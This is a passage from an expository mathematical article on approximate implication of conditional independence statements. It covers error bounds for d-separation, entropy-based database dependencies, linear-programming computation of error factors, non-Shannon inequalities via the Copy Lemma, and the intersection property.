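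The premises have to be the joint statements in the recursive basis, because checking variables one pair at a time can miss a dependence. For example, X₃ could be constant and X₁, X₂ and X₄ could be the three bits of the parity example. Then X₄ ⊥ X₁ | X₃ and X₄ ⊥ X₂ | X₃ hold exactly, but the premise X₄ ⊥ X₁X₂ | X₃ and the conclusion X₁ ⊥ X₄ | X₂ each have an error of 1 bit.

### How the bound grows with the graph

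The factor of 1 applies to the total error, so if the total is known, the size of the graph doesn't matter. If instead each premise has an error of up to ε, the bound grows linearly with the number of variables, because a graph with n variables has at most n − 1 nontrivial premises. A chain has n − 2, so with ε = 0.001 bits, the bound is 0.098 bits for a chain of 100 variables and 0.998 bits for a chain of 1,000. The second bound is nearly useless for a binary variable, since its mutual information with other variables can't exceed 1 bit anyway.

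Errors can in fact accumulate in this way. In one example, people in a line pass on what they know about a message X₁, and Xᵢ is what the i-th person knows. The second person learns nothing. Each later person receives everything the previous person knows and also overhears ε bits of new information about the message. Every premise of the chain then has an error of only ε, but the last person has (n − 2)ε bits of information about X₁. Since X₂ is constant, this is also the value of I(X₁;Xₙ|X₂). The error can grow like this until the listeners know the whole message.

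But many conclusions in a large graph depend on only a few premises. The d-separation test that Lauritzen and colleagues proposed, as Geiger and colleagues describe it, starts by deleting every node that is neither in A, B or C nor an ancestor of a node in them. The same nodes can be deleted before computing the error bound, because the remaining nodes form a graph whose premises follow from the original ones by decomposition, with no added error. In the chain of 1,000 variables, the bound on I(X₁;X₄|X₂) therefore uses only the premises for X₃ and X₄ and is 0.002 bits.

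Adding arrows can reduce the bound further. By Cowell's result, a new arrow never increases the diagram error, and the theorem applies as long as the conclusion still follows from d-separation in the new graph. In the chain of four variables, one can add X₂ → X₄, because X₂ also blocks the new trail. If I(X₂;X₄|X₃) is 0.015 bits, the diagram error and the bound on I(X₁;X₄|X₂) both fall from 0.03 to 0.015 bits.

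In the long chain, the gain is largest for X₁ ⊥ Xₙ | Xₙ₋₁. One can add every forward arrow among the first n − 1 variables without opening a trail from X₁ to Xₙ, because Xₙ₋₁ is still the only parent of Xₙ. Only the last premise then has any error, so the bound is ε regardless of the chain's length.

The theorem also affects how much one learns by testing a graph inferred from data. If the premises are nearly true, every d-separation statement is nearly true too, at least while the total error is small. Faller and Janzing argue that testing independencies that already follow from earlier tests is unlikely to expose a mistake in those tests, and that confirming these independencies can misleadingly seem to support the graph.

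## Bounds for database dependencies, saturated premises and marginal premises

Database rules, like Bayes nets, can supply premises with good error bounds. Designers rely on rules such as "each teacher teaches only one course", but real tables often break them in a few rows. If some rules imply another, the designer may want to know how badly a table can break the implied one. Most of these rules correspond to saturated statements, which are conditional independence statements that mention every variable. The best general factor in the error bound for saturated premises grows with the size of the conclusion, whereas for Bayes nets it is always 1.

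### Dependencies in a table

| Course | Teacher | Book |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | Ann | Red |
| Algebra | Ann | Blue |
| Algebra | Ben | Red |
| Algebra | Ben | Blue |
| Physics | Cai | Green |

In this table, any two rows with the same teacher also have the same course. This is a functional dependency, written Teacher → Course. The reverse, Course → Teacher, fails because algebra has two teachers.

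The table also satisfies a multivalued dependency, written Course ↠ Teacher | Book, which means that every teacher of a course appears with every book for that course. One can therefore store the table as a list of courses with teachers and a list of courses with books. Joining the two lists on the course gives back exactly the original rows.

Tony Lee connected these rules with entropy in 1987. Picking a row uniformly at random turns the columns into random variables. As Kenig and Suciu recount, Lee showed that Teacher → Course holds exactly when H(Course|Teacher) = 0, and that Course ↠ Teacher | Book holds exactly when I(Teacher;Book|Course) = 0. The second equivalence holds because the three columns make up the whole table, so no combination occurs twice. When the course is algebra, each listed pair of teacher and book is therefore equally likely, and teacher and book are independent exactly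 when every algebra teacher is paired with every algebra book.

If the fourth row is deleted, the functional dependency still holds, because deleting rows can't create a conflict between the remaining ones. But the multivalued dependency fails, with an error of 0.19 bits. *Mining Approximate Acyclic Schemes from Relations* (Kenig, Mundra and colleagues, 2019) gives this sensitivity to a single missing row as a reason to look for approximate dependencies in real data.

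The error of a functional dependency can also bound the number of rows that must be deleted to make the dependency hold. Suppose some columns X should form a key, meaning that they determine all the others, and the error is c bits. Kenig and Suciu note that the table then has at most 2ᶜ times as many rows as it has distinct values of X. If the error is 0.1 bits, deleting at most about 7 rows per 100 distinct values of X restores the key.

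### Why embedded dependencies do not translate

An embedded multivalued dependency makes the same demand on only some of the columns. Kenig and Suciu use a table with five rows to show that Lee's equivalence breaks down in this case. With names in place of their letters, it looks like this:

| Teacher | Book | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Red | Monday |
| Ben | Red | Monday |
| Ann | Blue | Monday |
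| Ben | Blue | Monday |
| Ben | Blue | Tuesday |

If we ignore the day, all four combinations of teacher and book occur, so the embedded dependency between teacher and book holds. But Ben appears with the blue book twice, once on Monday and once on Tuesday, so the probability that the teacher is Ann is 2/5 overall and 1/2 when the book is red. Teacher and book are therefore dependent, with a mutual information of 0.02 bits.

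The database rule depends only on which combinations occur, while entropy also depends on how often they occur. If teacher and book were independent, every combination would occur, so independence still implies the embedded dependency. The converse fails, which is why Kenig and Suciu leave embedded dependencies out of their results.

### The known factors

The table gives upper bounds on the error factor for a system of n variables. "Marginal" premises are statements without a condition, such as X ⊥ Y.

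| Premises | Conclusion | First published bound | Current bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated or functional | Functional dependency | 1 | 1 |
| Saturated and pairwise disjoint | Saturated statement | 1 | 1 |
| Saturated or functional | A ⊥ B \| C | \|A\| · \|B\|, at most n²/4 | min(\|A\|, \|B\|), at most n/2 |
| Marginal | A ⊥ B \| C | \|A\| · \|B\|, at most n²/4 | min(\|A\|, \|B\|), at most n/2 |

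Kenig and Suciu presented the first bounds for saturated and functional premises at a database conference in 2020 and published the full proofs in 2022. The first bound for marginal premises appeared in *Approximate Implication with d-Separation*. Kenig posted the sharper bounds in 2023 and published them in a journal in 2025.

A familiar case of the first row is the rule that Teacher → Course and Course → Department imply Teacher → Department. The errors satisfy

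H(Department|Teacher) ≤ H(Course|Teacher) + H(Department|Course).

In the second row, two saturated premises are disjoint if one side of either premise lies within the condition of the other. For example, A ⊥ BC | D and B ⊥ C | AD are disjoint because A is in the condition of the second. Together they imply B ⊥ AC | D with a factor of 1, since I(B;AC|D) = I(B;A|D) + I(B;C|AD).

Kenig and Suciu left open whether a factor of 1 is enough for every conclusion from saturated and functional premises. Kenig showed that it is enough when one side of the conclusion is a single variable. For other conclusions, the question still appears to be open. Without restrictions on the premises, a factor of 1 is not always enough, because some implications that follow from Shannon inequalities need a factor of at least 3.

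### Testing an implication on two rows

The proofs for saturated premises rely on tables with only two rows. Let W be the set of columns in which the two rows agree. A group of columns has entropy 0 if it lies inside W, because it is then constant. Otherwise it has entropy 1, because it takes two equally likely values. Therefore, I(Y;Z|X) is 1 if the rows agree on all of X but differ somewhere in Y and somewhere in Z, and 0 otherwise.

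If a two-row table violates the conclusion but none of the premises, the implication is false. For saturated and functional premises, if no two-row table is a counterexample, the implication holds for every distribution and even for every polymatroid. Sagiv and colleagues proved the corresponding fact about database rules in 1981, and Kenig and Suciu derived it again from their error bounds.

Take a table with five columns Z, P, Q, R and S, and two saturated premises:

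- PR ⊥ QS | Z, with error 0.02 bits
- PS ⊥ QR | Z, with error 0.03 bits

The conclusion is PQ ⊥ RS | Z. There are 31 two-row tables to consider, one for each set of columns in which the rows can differ. The conclusion fails in nine of them, where the rows agree on Z but differ in at least one of P and Q and at least one of R and S. In the four smallest cases the rows differ in exactly two columns:

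| Columns that differ | Premise that fails |
|---|---|
| P and R | PS ⊥ QR \| Z |
| P and S | PR ⊥ QS \| Z |
| Q and R | PR ⊥ QS \| Z |
| Q and S | PS ⊥ QR \| Z |

In the other five cases the rows differ in more columns, and a premise that failed before still fails. The implication therefore holds.

### The proof for two single variables

The central step in Kenig and Suciu's argument is a bound on the error of a conclusion x ⊥ y | Z, where x and y are single variables and Z can be any set. They show that if every premise mentions all the variables in the conclusion, as saturated premises always do, this error is at most the sum of the premise errors.

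Functional premises need some preparation. If W stands for all the columns outside X and Y, then

H(Y|X) = I(Y;W|X) + H(Y|XW).

Both terms on the right are errors of saturated statements, so one can replace X → Y with these two statements without changing the total error.

1. Take the two-row table whose rows agree on Z and nowhere else. The conclusion fails there, so some premise A ⊥ B | C must fail too. This means that C lies inside Z, and that A and B each contain a variable outside Z.
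2. Since x and y are not in C, each of them is in A or B. If they are on opposite sides, the conclusion follows from this one premise by deleting some variables and moving others into the condition. Neither operation adds any error, so the proof is complete.
3. Otherwise x and y are on the same side, say A. Choose a variable u from B that is not in Z, and add it to the conclusion: I(x;y|Z) ≤ I(x;uy|Z) = I(x;u|Z) + I(x;y|uZ).
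4. Split the premise to match. Let B₁ consist of u and the members of Z that are in B, and let B₂ be the rest of B. Then I(A;B|C) = I(A;B₁|C) + I(A;B₂|B₁C). The first part is at least I(x;u|Z).
5. Replace the premise with its second part, A ⊥ B₂ | B₁C, and replace the conclusion with x ⊥ y | uZ. Then start again from step 1.

Each round adds one variable to the condition, so the procedure must stop. Once Z contains every variable except x and y, any premise that fails in step 1 has x and y on opposite sides.

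Step 5 is valid only if the new premises imply the new conclusion, x ⊥ y | uZ. The old premises imply it because the chosen premise gives x ⊥ u | yZ, which combines with x ⊥ y | Z to give x ⊥ uy | Z, and weak union then gives x ⊥ y | uZ. In any two-row table where x ⊥ y | uZ fails, the rows agree on u and Z, so B₁ is constant and the discarded part of the premise, I(A;B₁|C), is zero. One of the remaining premises must therefore fail. The factor stays at 1 because each part of a premise is used to bound only one part of the conclusion.

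In the example, suppose we want to bound the error of P ⊥ R | Z. Two rows that agree only on Z violate both premises, so step 1 allows a choice. The premise PS ⊥ QR | Z has P and R on opposite sides and gives a bound of 0.03 bits immediately. The premise PR ⊥ QS | Z has them on the same side, so we need another variable, such as S:

I(P;R|Z) ≤ I(P;S|Z) + I(P;R|SZ).

The premise splits into I(PR;S|Z) + I(PR;Q|SZ), and the first term covers I(P;S|Z). In the next round, PS ⊥ QR | Z covers I(P;R|SZ). This route gives a bound of 0.05 bits, which is looser than 0.03 but still no more than the sum of the premise errors.

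### Larger conclusions

The chain rule cuts a larger conclusion A ⊥ B | C into the |A| · |B| statements about pairs mentioned earlier. In the example there are four:

I(PQ;RS|Z) = I(P;R|Z) + I(P;S|RZ) + I(Q;R|PZ) + I(Q;S|PRZ).

The theorem for single variables bounds each term by the total premise error of 0.05 bits, so the conclusion is at most 0.20 bits. The bound depends on n because the number of terms is greatest when A and B each contain half of the n variables, which gives (n/2)² = n²/4 terms.

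Kenig's improvement is to cut only one side. Kenig proves that a conclusion a ⊥ B | C, with a single variable a and any set B, already has a factor of 1. The proof again picks a premise that fails on a two-row table, splits it by the chain rule and proceeds by induction on the size of the condition. The number of pieces is then the size of the smaller side. In the example,

I(PQ;RS|Z) = I(P;RS|Z) + I(Q;RS|PZ),

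and each term is at most 0.05 bits, so the bound falls to 0.10 bits.

Even this counts each premise twice. Writing out the entropies shows that the conclusion's error is exactly

0.05 − I(P;Q|Z) − I(P;Q|RSZ) − I(R;S|PZ) − I(R;S|QZ).

The subtracted terms are all nonnegative, so the true bound is 0.05 bits. The factor for this implication is exactly 1, because if P and S are dependent and the other columns are constant, the conclusion's error equals the sum of the premise errors. Looking for a direct identity before using the general bound can therefore be worthwhile when a conclusion has several variables on both sides.

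For functional conclusions, Kenig and Suciu avoid counting the same premise repeatedly. To prove Z → uX, where u is a single variable, they use H(uX|Z) = H(u|Z) + H(X|uZ). They then split every premise into two parts, so that the first parts imply Z → u and the second parts imply uZ → X. Each part of a premise is again used to bound only one term, so the factor remains 1 however many variables X contains. For independence conclusions, no such split is known to work in general.

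### Premises without conditions

The two-row test is unreliable for marginal premises. For example, X ⊥ Y and X ⊥ Z do not imply X ⊥ YZ, as the parity example shows, but no two-row table is a counterexample. If two rows differ in X and somewhere in YZ, they differ in Y or in Z, so one of the premises fails too.

Kenig's proof for marginal premises therefore uses a larger version of the parity example. For a conclusion A ⊥ B | C, the variables in the conclusion are fair bits, random except that their sum is always even. Every other variable is a separate fair coin. Any group of variables that leaves out at least one of the linked bits is fully independent. A premise that omits a variable of the conclusion thus has zero error, while the conclusion has an error of 1 bit. So if the implication is true, at least one premise must mention every variable in the conclusion. Kenig also shows that deleting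 all variables outside the conclusion from the premises preserves the implication.

The proof then bounds a conclusion a ⊥ B | C in which a is a single variable. In the main case, the premise that mentions everything has the form aB₁C₁ ⊥ B₂C₂, where B₁ and B₂ together make up B, and C₁ and C₂ make up C. The chain rule gives

I(aB₁C₁;B₂C₂) = I(aB₁C₁;C₂) + I(aB₁C₁;B₂|C₂),

I(a;B|C) = I(a;B₁|C) + I(a;B₂|B₁C).

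The last term of the first line is at least as large as the last term of the second, which leaves the smaller conclusion a ⊥ B₁ | C. The unused part of the premise, aB₁C₁ ⊥ C₂, has no condition, so it can be used with the other marginal premises in the next round of the induction. The factor is again 1 for a single variable a. For a larger conclusion, splitting the smaller side into single variables gives a factor of min(|A|, |B|).

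### Finding approximate schemas in real tables

Kenig and colleagues used these ideas in a program called Maimon, which looks for ways to split a large table into smaller ones. A schema, or list of smaller tables, is acyclic if its tables can be arranged in a tree so that those containing any given column are connected. The tree for m tables has m − 1 links, and each link stands for a multivalued dependency. Given the columns that the two linked tables share, the remaining columns on one side of the link are independent of those on the other.

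The error J of the whole schema is the sum of the entropies of the small tables, minus the entropies of the columns shared across each link, minus the entropy of the full table. Kenig and colleagues prove that J is at least the largest error among the m − 1 dependencies and at most the sum of their errors. So if every dependency has an error of at most ε, J is at most (m − 1)ε.

The number of multivalued dependencies grows roughly as 3ⁿ in the number of columns n, so a program can't list them all for a wide table. Maimon searches only for dependencies whose condition is as small as possible for separating some pair of columns, and whose sides can't be split further within the allowed error. Kenig and colleagues justify this restriction with the same cutting argument as before. Any other approximate dependency Y ⊥ W | X breaks into |Y| · |W| statements about pairs, and the error of each is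 at most the error of one dependency on Maimon's list.

The approximate search is still harder than the exact one. Exact dependencies that share the same condition combine into a single finest one, but approximate dependencies may not. For example, in a two-row table whose rows differ in each of columns A, B and C, splitting off any one column gives an error of 1 bit, while splitting all three apart gives 2 bits. With a threshold of 1 bit, the program has to keep three separate dependencies instead of one.

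Kenig and colleagues tested Maimon on 20 real data sets. The search for exact dependencies reached the five-hour time limit on five of them. They examined one data set, Nursery, in detail. It contains 12,960 applications to nursery schools, with eight columns about the family and one for the priority of the application. No exact split exists. When they raised the allowed J from 0 to 0.5 bits, Maimon found 415 acyclic schemas. One of them, with J = 0.277, replaces the table with four smaller ones and needs 95.7% fewer cells. The saving is this large because the data are dense, with as many rows as there are possible combinations of the eight family columns.

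The drawback of an approximate schema is that joining the small tables produces spurious rows, which were not in the original table. For the schema with four tables, the number of spurious rows is 26.8% of the number of original rows. Several other schemas for Nursery save more than 80% of the cells with fewer than 10% spurious rows. Across the data sets, J could be as high as 0.1 to 0.3 bits with spurious rows still below 20%.

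Kenig and Weinberger (2022), in *Quantifying the Loss of Acyclic Join Dependencies*, explain part of this relationship. They show that J is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the table's distribution to any distribution that satisfies the schema exactly. The uniform distribution over the joined table is one such distribution. If joining adds a fraction ρ of spurious rows, the divergence to it is log₂(1 + ρ), so

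J ≤ log₂(1 + ρ).

An error of 0.277 bits therefore means at least 21% spurious rows, not far below the 26.8% in the Nursery schema.

A small J, however, does not guarantee few spurious rows. Suppose a two-column table pairs each of 1,000 values in the first column with each of 1,000 values in the second, and has 1,000 more rows whose values appear nowhere else. The two columns have a mutual information of only 0.021 bits, because the extra rows are about a thousandth of the table. But splitting the columns apart and joining them again gives 2,000 × 2,000 = 4 million rows instead of about 1 million, so ρ is about 3. Kenig and Weinberger prove that such cases are rare among tables drawn uniformly at random. For these tables, log₂(1 + ρ) is with high probability at most J plus a term that vanishes as the tables grow.

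## Computing the smallest error factor and how it grows with the number of variables

Most implications outside the classes with a known factor of 1 or n/2 require computing the factor. Raymond Yeung showed in the 1990s how to test entropy inequalities with a linear program, which maximizes or minimizes a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. The same method finds the smallest error factor provable from Shannon inequalities.

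### The program and its dual

The unknowns are the 2ⁿ − 1 joint entropies. The program is to

- maximize the error of the conclusion,
- with the premise errors adding up to 1,
- over all polymatroids.

The sum can be fixed at 1 without loss of generality, because multiplying all entropies by the same positive number gives another polymatroid with the same ratio of errors. The maximum is therefore the smallest λ that works for every polymatroid, though a smaller λ may work if only probability distributions are considered.

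The program doesn't need every Shannon inequality, because all of them follow from two "elemental" kinds (Guo, Yeung and Gao, 2024, *Proving Information Inequalities by Gaussian Elimination*). In the first kind, the entropy of a single variable given all the others is non-negative. In the second, I(X;Y|K) is non-negative for single variables X and Y and any set K of other variables.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimum. Here the dual looks for the smallest λ for which

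λ · (sum of the premise errors) − (error of the conclusion)

is a sum of elemental quantities with non-negative weights. Since no elemental quantity is negative, such an identity is a complete proof of the bound, and anyone can check it by expanding the entropies.

If the individual premise errors are known, one can use them as separate upper limits instead of fixing their sum. The maximum is then the best bound given those errors, and the dual gives each premise its own coefficient.

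### A three-variable example

Suppose A determines Z, B also determines Z, and A and B are independent. Then Z must be constant. The premise errors are H(Z|A), H(Z|B) and I(A;B), and the error of the conclusion is H(Z). Expanding the premise errors and cancelling H(A) and H(B) gives the program:

maximize H(Z), subject to H(AZ) + H(BZ) − H(AB) = 1.

There are seven unknowns and nine elemental inequalities, which say that these quantities are non-negative:

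- H(A|BZ), H(B|AZ), H(Z|AB)
- I(A;B), I(A;Z), I(B;Z)
- I(A;B|Z), I(A;Z|B), I(B;Z|A)

To solve the dual, we need to write λ · [H(AZ) + H(BZ) − H(AB)] − H(Z) as a weighted sum of these nine. Only one of them contains −H(Z), namely I(A;B|Z) = H(AZ) + H(BZ) − H(ABZ) − H(Z), so its weight must be at least 1. With λ = 1 and a weight of exactly 1, the remainder is H(ABZ) − H(AB), which is H(Z|AB) and also on the list. The result is

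I(A;B) + H(Z|A) + H(Z|B) = H(Z) + I(A;B|Z) + H(Z|AB).

So H(Z) is at most the sum of the premise errors. If A, B and Z are copies of one fair bit, H(Z) and this sum are both 1, so the smallest error factor is exactly 1.

### Why the maximum is finite

Finitely many linear inequalities define the polymatroids, so every polymatroid is a sum of non-negative multiples of finitely many basic ones, called extreme rays. The ratio of conclusion error to premise error for a sum can't exceed the largest ratio among its parts, so checking the extreme rays is enough to find the smallest error factor.

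A ray with a positive premise error has a finite ratio, and a ray whose premise errors are all zero has zero conclusion error by the exact implication. The factor is therefore the largest of finitely many finite ratios. This argument fails for distributions on four or more variables because no finite list of linear inequalities describes their entropies, as František Matúš proved.

### Implications that need a larger factor

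Four variables are enough for a factor of 2. The premises are A ⊥ B | C, A ⊥ B | D, C ⊥ D and A → B, and the conclusion is that B is constant. We have H(B|C) ≤ I(A;B|C) + H(B|A), and the same with D in place of C. The three-variable inequality, applied to C, D and B, gives H(B) ≤ I(C;D) + H(B|C) + H(B|D). Together,

H(B) ≤ I(A;B|C) + I(A;B|D) + I(C;D) + 2H(B|A).

The factor of 2 is necessary, as the following polymatroid shows. Each variable has 2 bits, C and D together have 4, every other pair has 3, and every larger group has 4. The three independencies then hold exactly, H(B|A) is 1 and H(B) is 2.

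No distribution has these entropies, but some come arbitrarily close to the factor of 2. Let C and D record two independent faults, each with a probability of 1%. A records whether at least one fault occurred, and B records whether both did. The three independencies hold exactly. H(B) is 0.00147 bits and H(B|A) is 0.00091 bits, so their ratio is 1.62. The ratio approaches 2 as the faults become rarer.

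Kenig and Suciu at first conjectured that a factor of 1 was always enough for polymatroids. Their counterexample has six variables:

H(Z) ≤ 3H(Z|A) + 2H(Z|B) + I(A;E) + I(C;D|E) + I(A;B|D) + I(A;B|C).

It comes from *Linear rank inequalities on five or more variables* (Dougherty, Freiling and Zeger, 2009), where both coefficients are 5 instead of 3 and 2. Kenig and Suciu checked by computer that 3 and 2 are enough and that neither can be reduced on its own.

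The proof uses a lemma from Dougherty and colleagues, by which replacing A with Z in I(A;S|T) adds at most H(Z|A) to the error, for any S and T. It gives four bounds:

- H(Z|C) ≤ I(A;B|C) + H(Z|A) + H(Z|B)
- H(Z|D) ≤ I(A;B|D) + H(Z|A) + H(Z|B)
- H(Z|E) ≤ I(C;D|E) + H(Z|C) + H(Z|D)
- I(Z;E) ≤ I(A;E) + H(Z|A)

Since H(Z) = H(Z|E) + I(Z;E), adding these up gives the inequality. The coefficient 3 counts the three uses of A → Z.

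Separate coefficients don't settle the single factor, because raising the other coefficients might allow a smaller 3. But there is a polymatroid in which H(Z|A) = 1, all other premise errors are zero and H(Z) = 3, so the factor is exactly 3. In this polymatroid, B is a copy of Z, and the entropies of the other groups are as follows:

| Groups | Entropy |
|---|---|
| E | 2 |
| C, D, Z | 3 |
| A, CE, DE, CZ, DZ, EZ | 4 |
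| AC, AD, AZ, CD, CDZ, CEZ, DEZ | 5 |
| all others | 6 |

### How fast the worst case grows

Linking copies of the four-variable implication makes the factor grow exponentially. The construction uses k blocks of variables Aᵢ, Bᵢ, Cᵢ and Dᵢ, each with the same three independencies as before. The first block keeps the premise A₁ → B₁, and each later block has AᵢBᵢ₋₁ → Bᵢ instead. If Bᵢ₋₁ is constant, Aᵢ alone determines Bᵢ, so B₁ through Bₖ must all be constant.

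An error of 1 bit in A₁ → B₁ allows H(B₁) = 2, which in turn allows H(B₂) = 4. The bound on H(Bₖ) is 2ᵏ bits, and some polymatroid reaches it. To construct this polymatroid, multiply the entropies of the four-variable polymatroid by 2ⁱ⁻¹ in block i. Then join each block to the earlier ones by the rule

H(ST) = min{ H(S) + H(T), H(SBᵢ₋₁) + H(TBᵢ) − 2ⁱ⁻¹ },

where S is a set of variables from the earlier blocks and T a set from block i. The rule preserves the Shannon inequalities and the entropies inside each block, and it makes AᵢBᵢ₋₁ → Bᵢ exact. With n = 4k variables, the factor is therefore 2^(n/4), which is 32 for 20 variables and 1,024 for 40.

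Kenig and Suciu prove an upper bound of (2ⁿ)! on the factor, which is about 2 × 10¹³ for four variables. They did not expect this bound to be tight, and the extreme rays give a smaller one. Each ray solves 2ⁿ − 2 equations with at most four nonzero coefficients each, all 1 or −1. Hadamard's inequality for determinants then implies that the ray can be scaled so that its entropies are whole numbers no larger than 2^(2ⁿ−2). The premise errors of the scaled ray add up to at least 1 unless they are all zero, so the factor is also at most 2^(2ⁿ−2).

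For four variables this gives 16,384, which is still far too high. *Non-Shannon Information Inequalities in Four Random Variables* (Dougherty, Freiling and Zeger, 2011) lists the actual rays, whose whole-number entropies are at most 4, so no implication among four variables needs a factor above 4. For large n, the gap between 2^(n/4) and 2^(2ⁿ−2) remains enormous.

### The size of the program and the available software

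There are n + C(n,2) · 2ⁿ⁻² elemental inequalities, where C(n,2) is the number of pairs of variables.

| Variables | Unknown entropies | Elemental inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 28 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 11,530 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 49,807,380 |

Merging variables first often helps. If two variables always occur together in the premises and the conclusion, one can treat them as a single variable without changing the factor. Each merger roughly halves the number of unknowns.

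Several programs can prove Shannon inequalities:

- **ITIP**, by Yeung and Ying-On Yan, was the first and runs in MATLAB. Xitip and minitip are versions in C, and oXitip runs on the web.
- **AITIP** is an online service that looks for either a proof or a disproof. Guo and colleagues note that it also gives hints for constructing a smallest counterexample. The code of convexsoft's *AITIP* can use a graphics card for larger problems.
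- **PSITIP**, a Python library, is the most general. Li (2021), in *An Automated Theorem Proving Framework for Information-Theoretic Results*, designed it to handle statements that some additional variable exists. It can also search for example distributions and write readable proofs.

Guo and colleagues' method uses exact algebra, which avoids the rounding errors of numerical solvers. In one four-variable example with six exact constraints, it reduces the 28 elemental inequalities to 18 and then finds a proof without solving a linear program.

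These programs mostly check whether a given inequality holds. To find the factor, one can enter "error of the conclusion ≤ λ × sum of the premise errors" and narrow down λ by trial. A quicker first test is to set all the premise errors to zero and see whether the program can prove the exact implication. If it can, a finite factor exists, and the weights on the premises in the dual solution are valid coefficients, though not always the smallest. *User Manual CAI version-1.0* (2019), the guide to another toolbox, describes earlier work that generated readable proofs from the dual solution.

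### When the program has no maximum

If the maximum is infinite, some polymatroid has zero premise errors and a positive conclusion error. There are three possible explanations:

- **The implication is false.** A single distribution that satisfies the premises but not the conclusion settles the matter.
- **The implication is true but needs an inequality beyond Shannon's.** The polymatroid is then not a limit of distributions, and a finite factor may still exist.
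- **The implication is true for all distributions but has no finite factor.** The inequality behind it is then essentially conditional.

As Li points out, failure to find a Shannon proof does not show that an implication is false. Take the following five premises, with errors e₁ to e₅, and the conclusion A ⊥ B:

- A ⊥ B | C (e₁)
- A ⊥ C | B (e₂)
- B ⊥ C | A (e₃)
- A ⊥ B | D (e₄)
- C ⊥ D (e₅)

The four-variable polymatroid from before satisfies all five conditions exactly but has I(A;B) = 1, so the program has no maximum. The implication still holds for every distribution, with an error factor of at most 2, but the proof needs an extra variable.

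### Copying a variable

The extra variable R is a second version of C. One generates it by drawing values of A, B, C and D, then drawing a new value of C from its conditional distribution given the values of A and B alone. R then has the same joint distribution with A and B as C does, and R ⊥ CD | AB holds exactly. Dougherty and colleagues call this the Copy Lemma. Such a copy exists for every distribution, but not for every polymatroid.

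Since R behaves like C towards A and B, the statements A ⊥ B | R, A ⊥ R | B and B ⊥ R | A have errors e₁, e₂ and e₃. The usual bookkeeping now gives a proof, in which each step is a contraction, followed by decomposition where needed:

| Step | Statement | Combines | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R ⊥ BCD \| A | R ⊥ B \| A and R ⊥ CD \| AB | e₃ |
| 2 | R ⊥ ACD \| B | R ⊥ A \| B and R ⊥ CD \| AB | e₂ |
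| 3 | B ⊥ R \| D | A ⊥ B \| D and B ⊥ R \| AD (from step 1) | e₃ + e₄ |
| 4 | C ⊥ R \| D | step 3 and C ⊥ R \| BD (from step 2) | e₂ + e₃ + e₄ |
| 5 | C ⊥ R | C ⊥ D and step 4 | e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + e₅ |
| 6 | A ⊥ R \| C | A ⊥ B \| C and A ⊥ R \| BC (from step 2) | e₁ + e₂ |
| 7 | A ⊥ R | steps 5 and 6 | e₁ + 2e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + e₅ |
| 8 | A ⊥ B | step 7 and A ⊥ B \| R | 2e₁ + 2e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + e₅ |

The final bound does not contain R, so it holds for the original four variables. It is slightly weaker than the first known non-Shannon inequality, which Zhen Zhang and Yeung published in 1998, because it has 2e₂ where theirs has e₂. Their proof used two extra variables, and Dougherty and colleagues showed that one is enough.

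Copying adds the entropies of groups containing R to the linear program as new unknowns. It also adds the equations H(R) = H(C), H(AR) = H(AC), H(BR) = H(BC), H(ABR) = H(ABC) and I(CD;R|AB) = 0. If the maximum becomes finite, it is a valid factor for all distributions. Copying can also lower a factor that was already finite. But each copy doubles the size of the program, and it isn't obvious in advance which variables to copy.

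Dougherty and colleagues searched for new four-variable inequalities by testing each possible copy against the extreme rays. With one extra variable they found only the Zhang–Yeung inequality, and with two they found six more. A search with four extra variables and three copying steps took an estimated 50 to 100 years of processor time. *Information Inequalities for Five Random Variables* (2025) extends the search to five variables with a more general method, which chooses the distribution with the largest entropy among those with prescribed marginals.

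Csirmaz notes that nobody knows whether this method can prove anything that repeated copying cannot, or whether either method yields every valid entropy inequality. So all three explanations remain possible if the program still has no maximum after many copies.

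## The intersection property and why positive probabilities do not rescue it

The linear program also has no maximum for one of the best-known rules about conditional independence, the intersection property:

A ⊥ B | C and A ⊥ C | B together imply A ⊥ BC.

The intersection property, which infers A ⊥ BC from A ⊥ B | C and A ⊥ C | B, is false for some distributions. Let A, B and C be three copies of one fair bit. Once C is known, B gives no further information about A, so A ⊥ B | C holds exactly, and A ⊥ C | B holds for the same reason. But B and C determine A, so I(A;BC) is 1 bit.

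The usual remedy is to assume a strictly positive distribution, in which every combination of values has a probability above zero. The proof is then short. The premises say that P(a|b,c) equals both P(a|c) and P(a|b), so

P(a|b) = P(a|c)

for every pair (b, c) that can occur. In a strictly positive distribution every pair can occur. Keeping c fixed and varying b shows that P(a|b) is the same for all b, so it must equal P(a). Hence P(a|b,c) = P(a), which is the conclusion. If all three statements also have a variable D in their condition, the same argument works separately for each value of D.

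So the exact implication holds for all strictly positive distributions. But even for these distributions, no constant multiple of the premise errors bounds the error in the conclusion, and neither does any weaker function of them.

### Which pairs of values must be possible

The proof needs less than strict positivity. We can draw a graph with one node for each value of B and one for each value of C, joining b to c if the two can occur together. The equation P(a|b) = P(a|c) holds along every edge, so the conditional distribution of A is the same throughout each connected component. If the graph is connected, the intersection property holds for any A. If it isn't, the property fails when A records which component the pair (B, C) falls in. B and C then each determine A, which makes both premises exact, but A is not independent of (B, C).

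For three copies of a fair bit, the graph consists of two separate edges, one joining the zeros and one joining the ones.

Statisticians, information theorists and algebraists found this condition independently, according to Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*. The algebraic version began as a conjecture by Dustin Cartwright and Alexander Engström, which Fink (2009), in *The binomial ideal of the intersection axiom for conditional probabilities*, proved. The distributions that satisfy both premises form several families, one for each way of sorting the values of B and C into matching blocks. Within a block, the distribution of A does not change. If B and C are binary, there are three families:

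- A is independent of BC.
- B always equals C.
- B always differs from C.

With binary B and C, the property can therefore fail only if each determines the other. If B and C can take more values, it can fail even when no variable determines another. For example, suppose a fair coin picks one of two blocks of two values, B and C each take a value from that block at random, and A is a noisy reading of the coin. Both premises then hold exactly.

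The condition is similar for variables with a continuous density. In *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence*, Peters (2014) considers the regions of the plane where the joint density of B and C is positive. The property holds for every A exactly when one can get from any region to any other in steps parallel to the axes, which may jump over gaps. It therefore holds whenever there is only one connected region.

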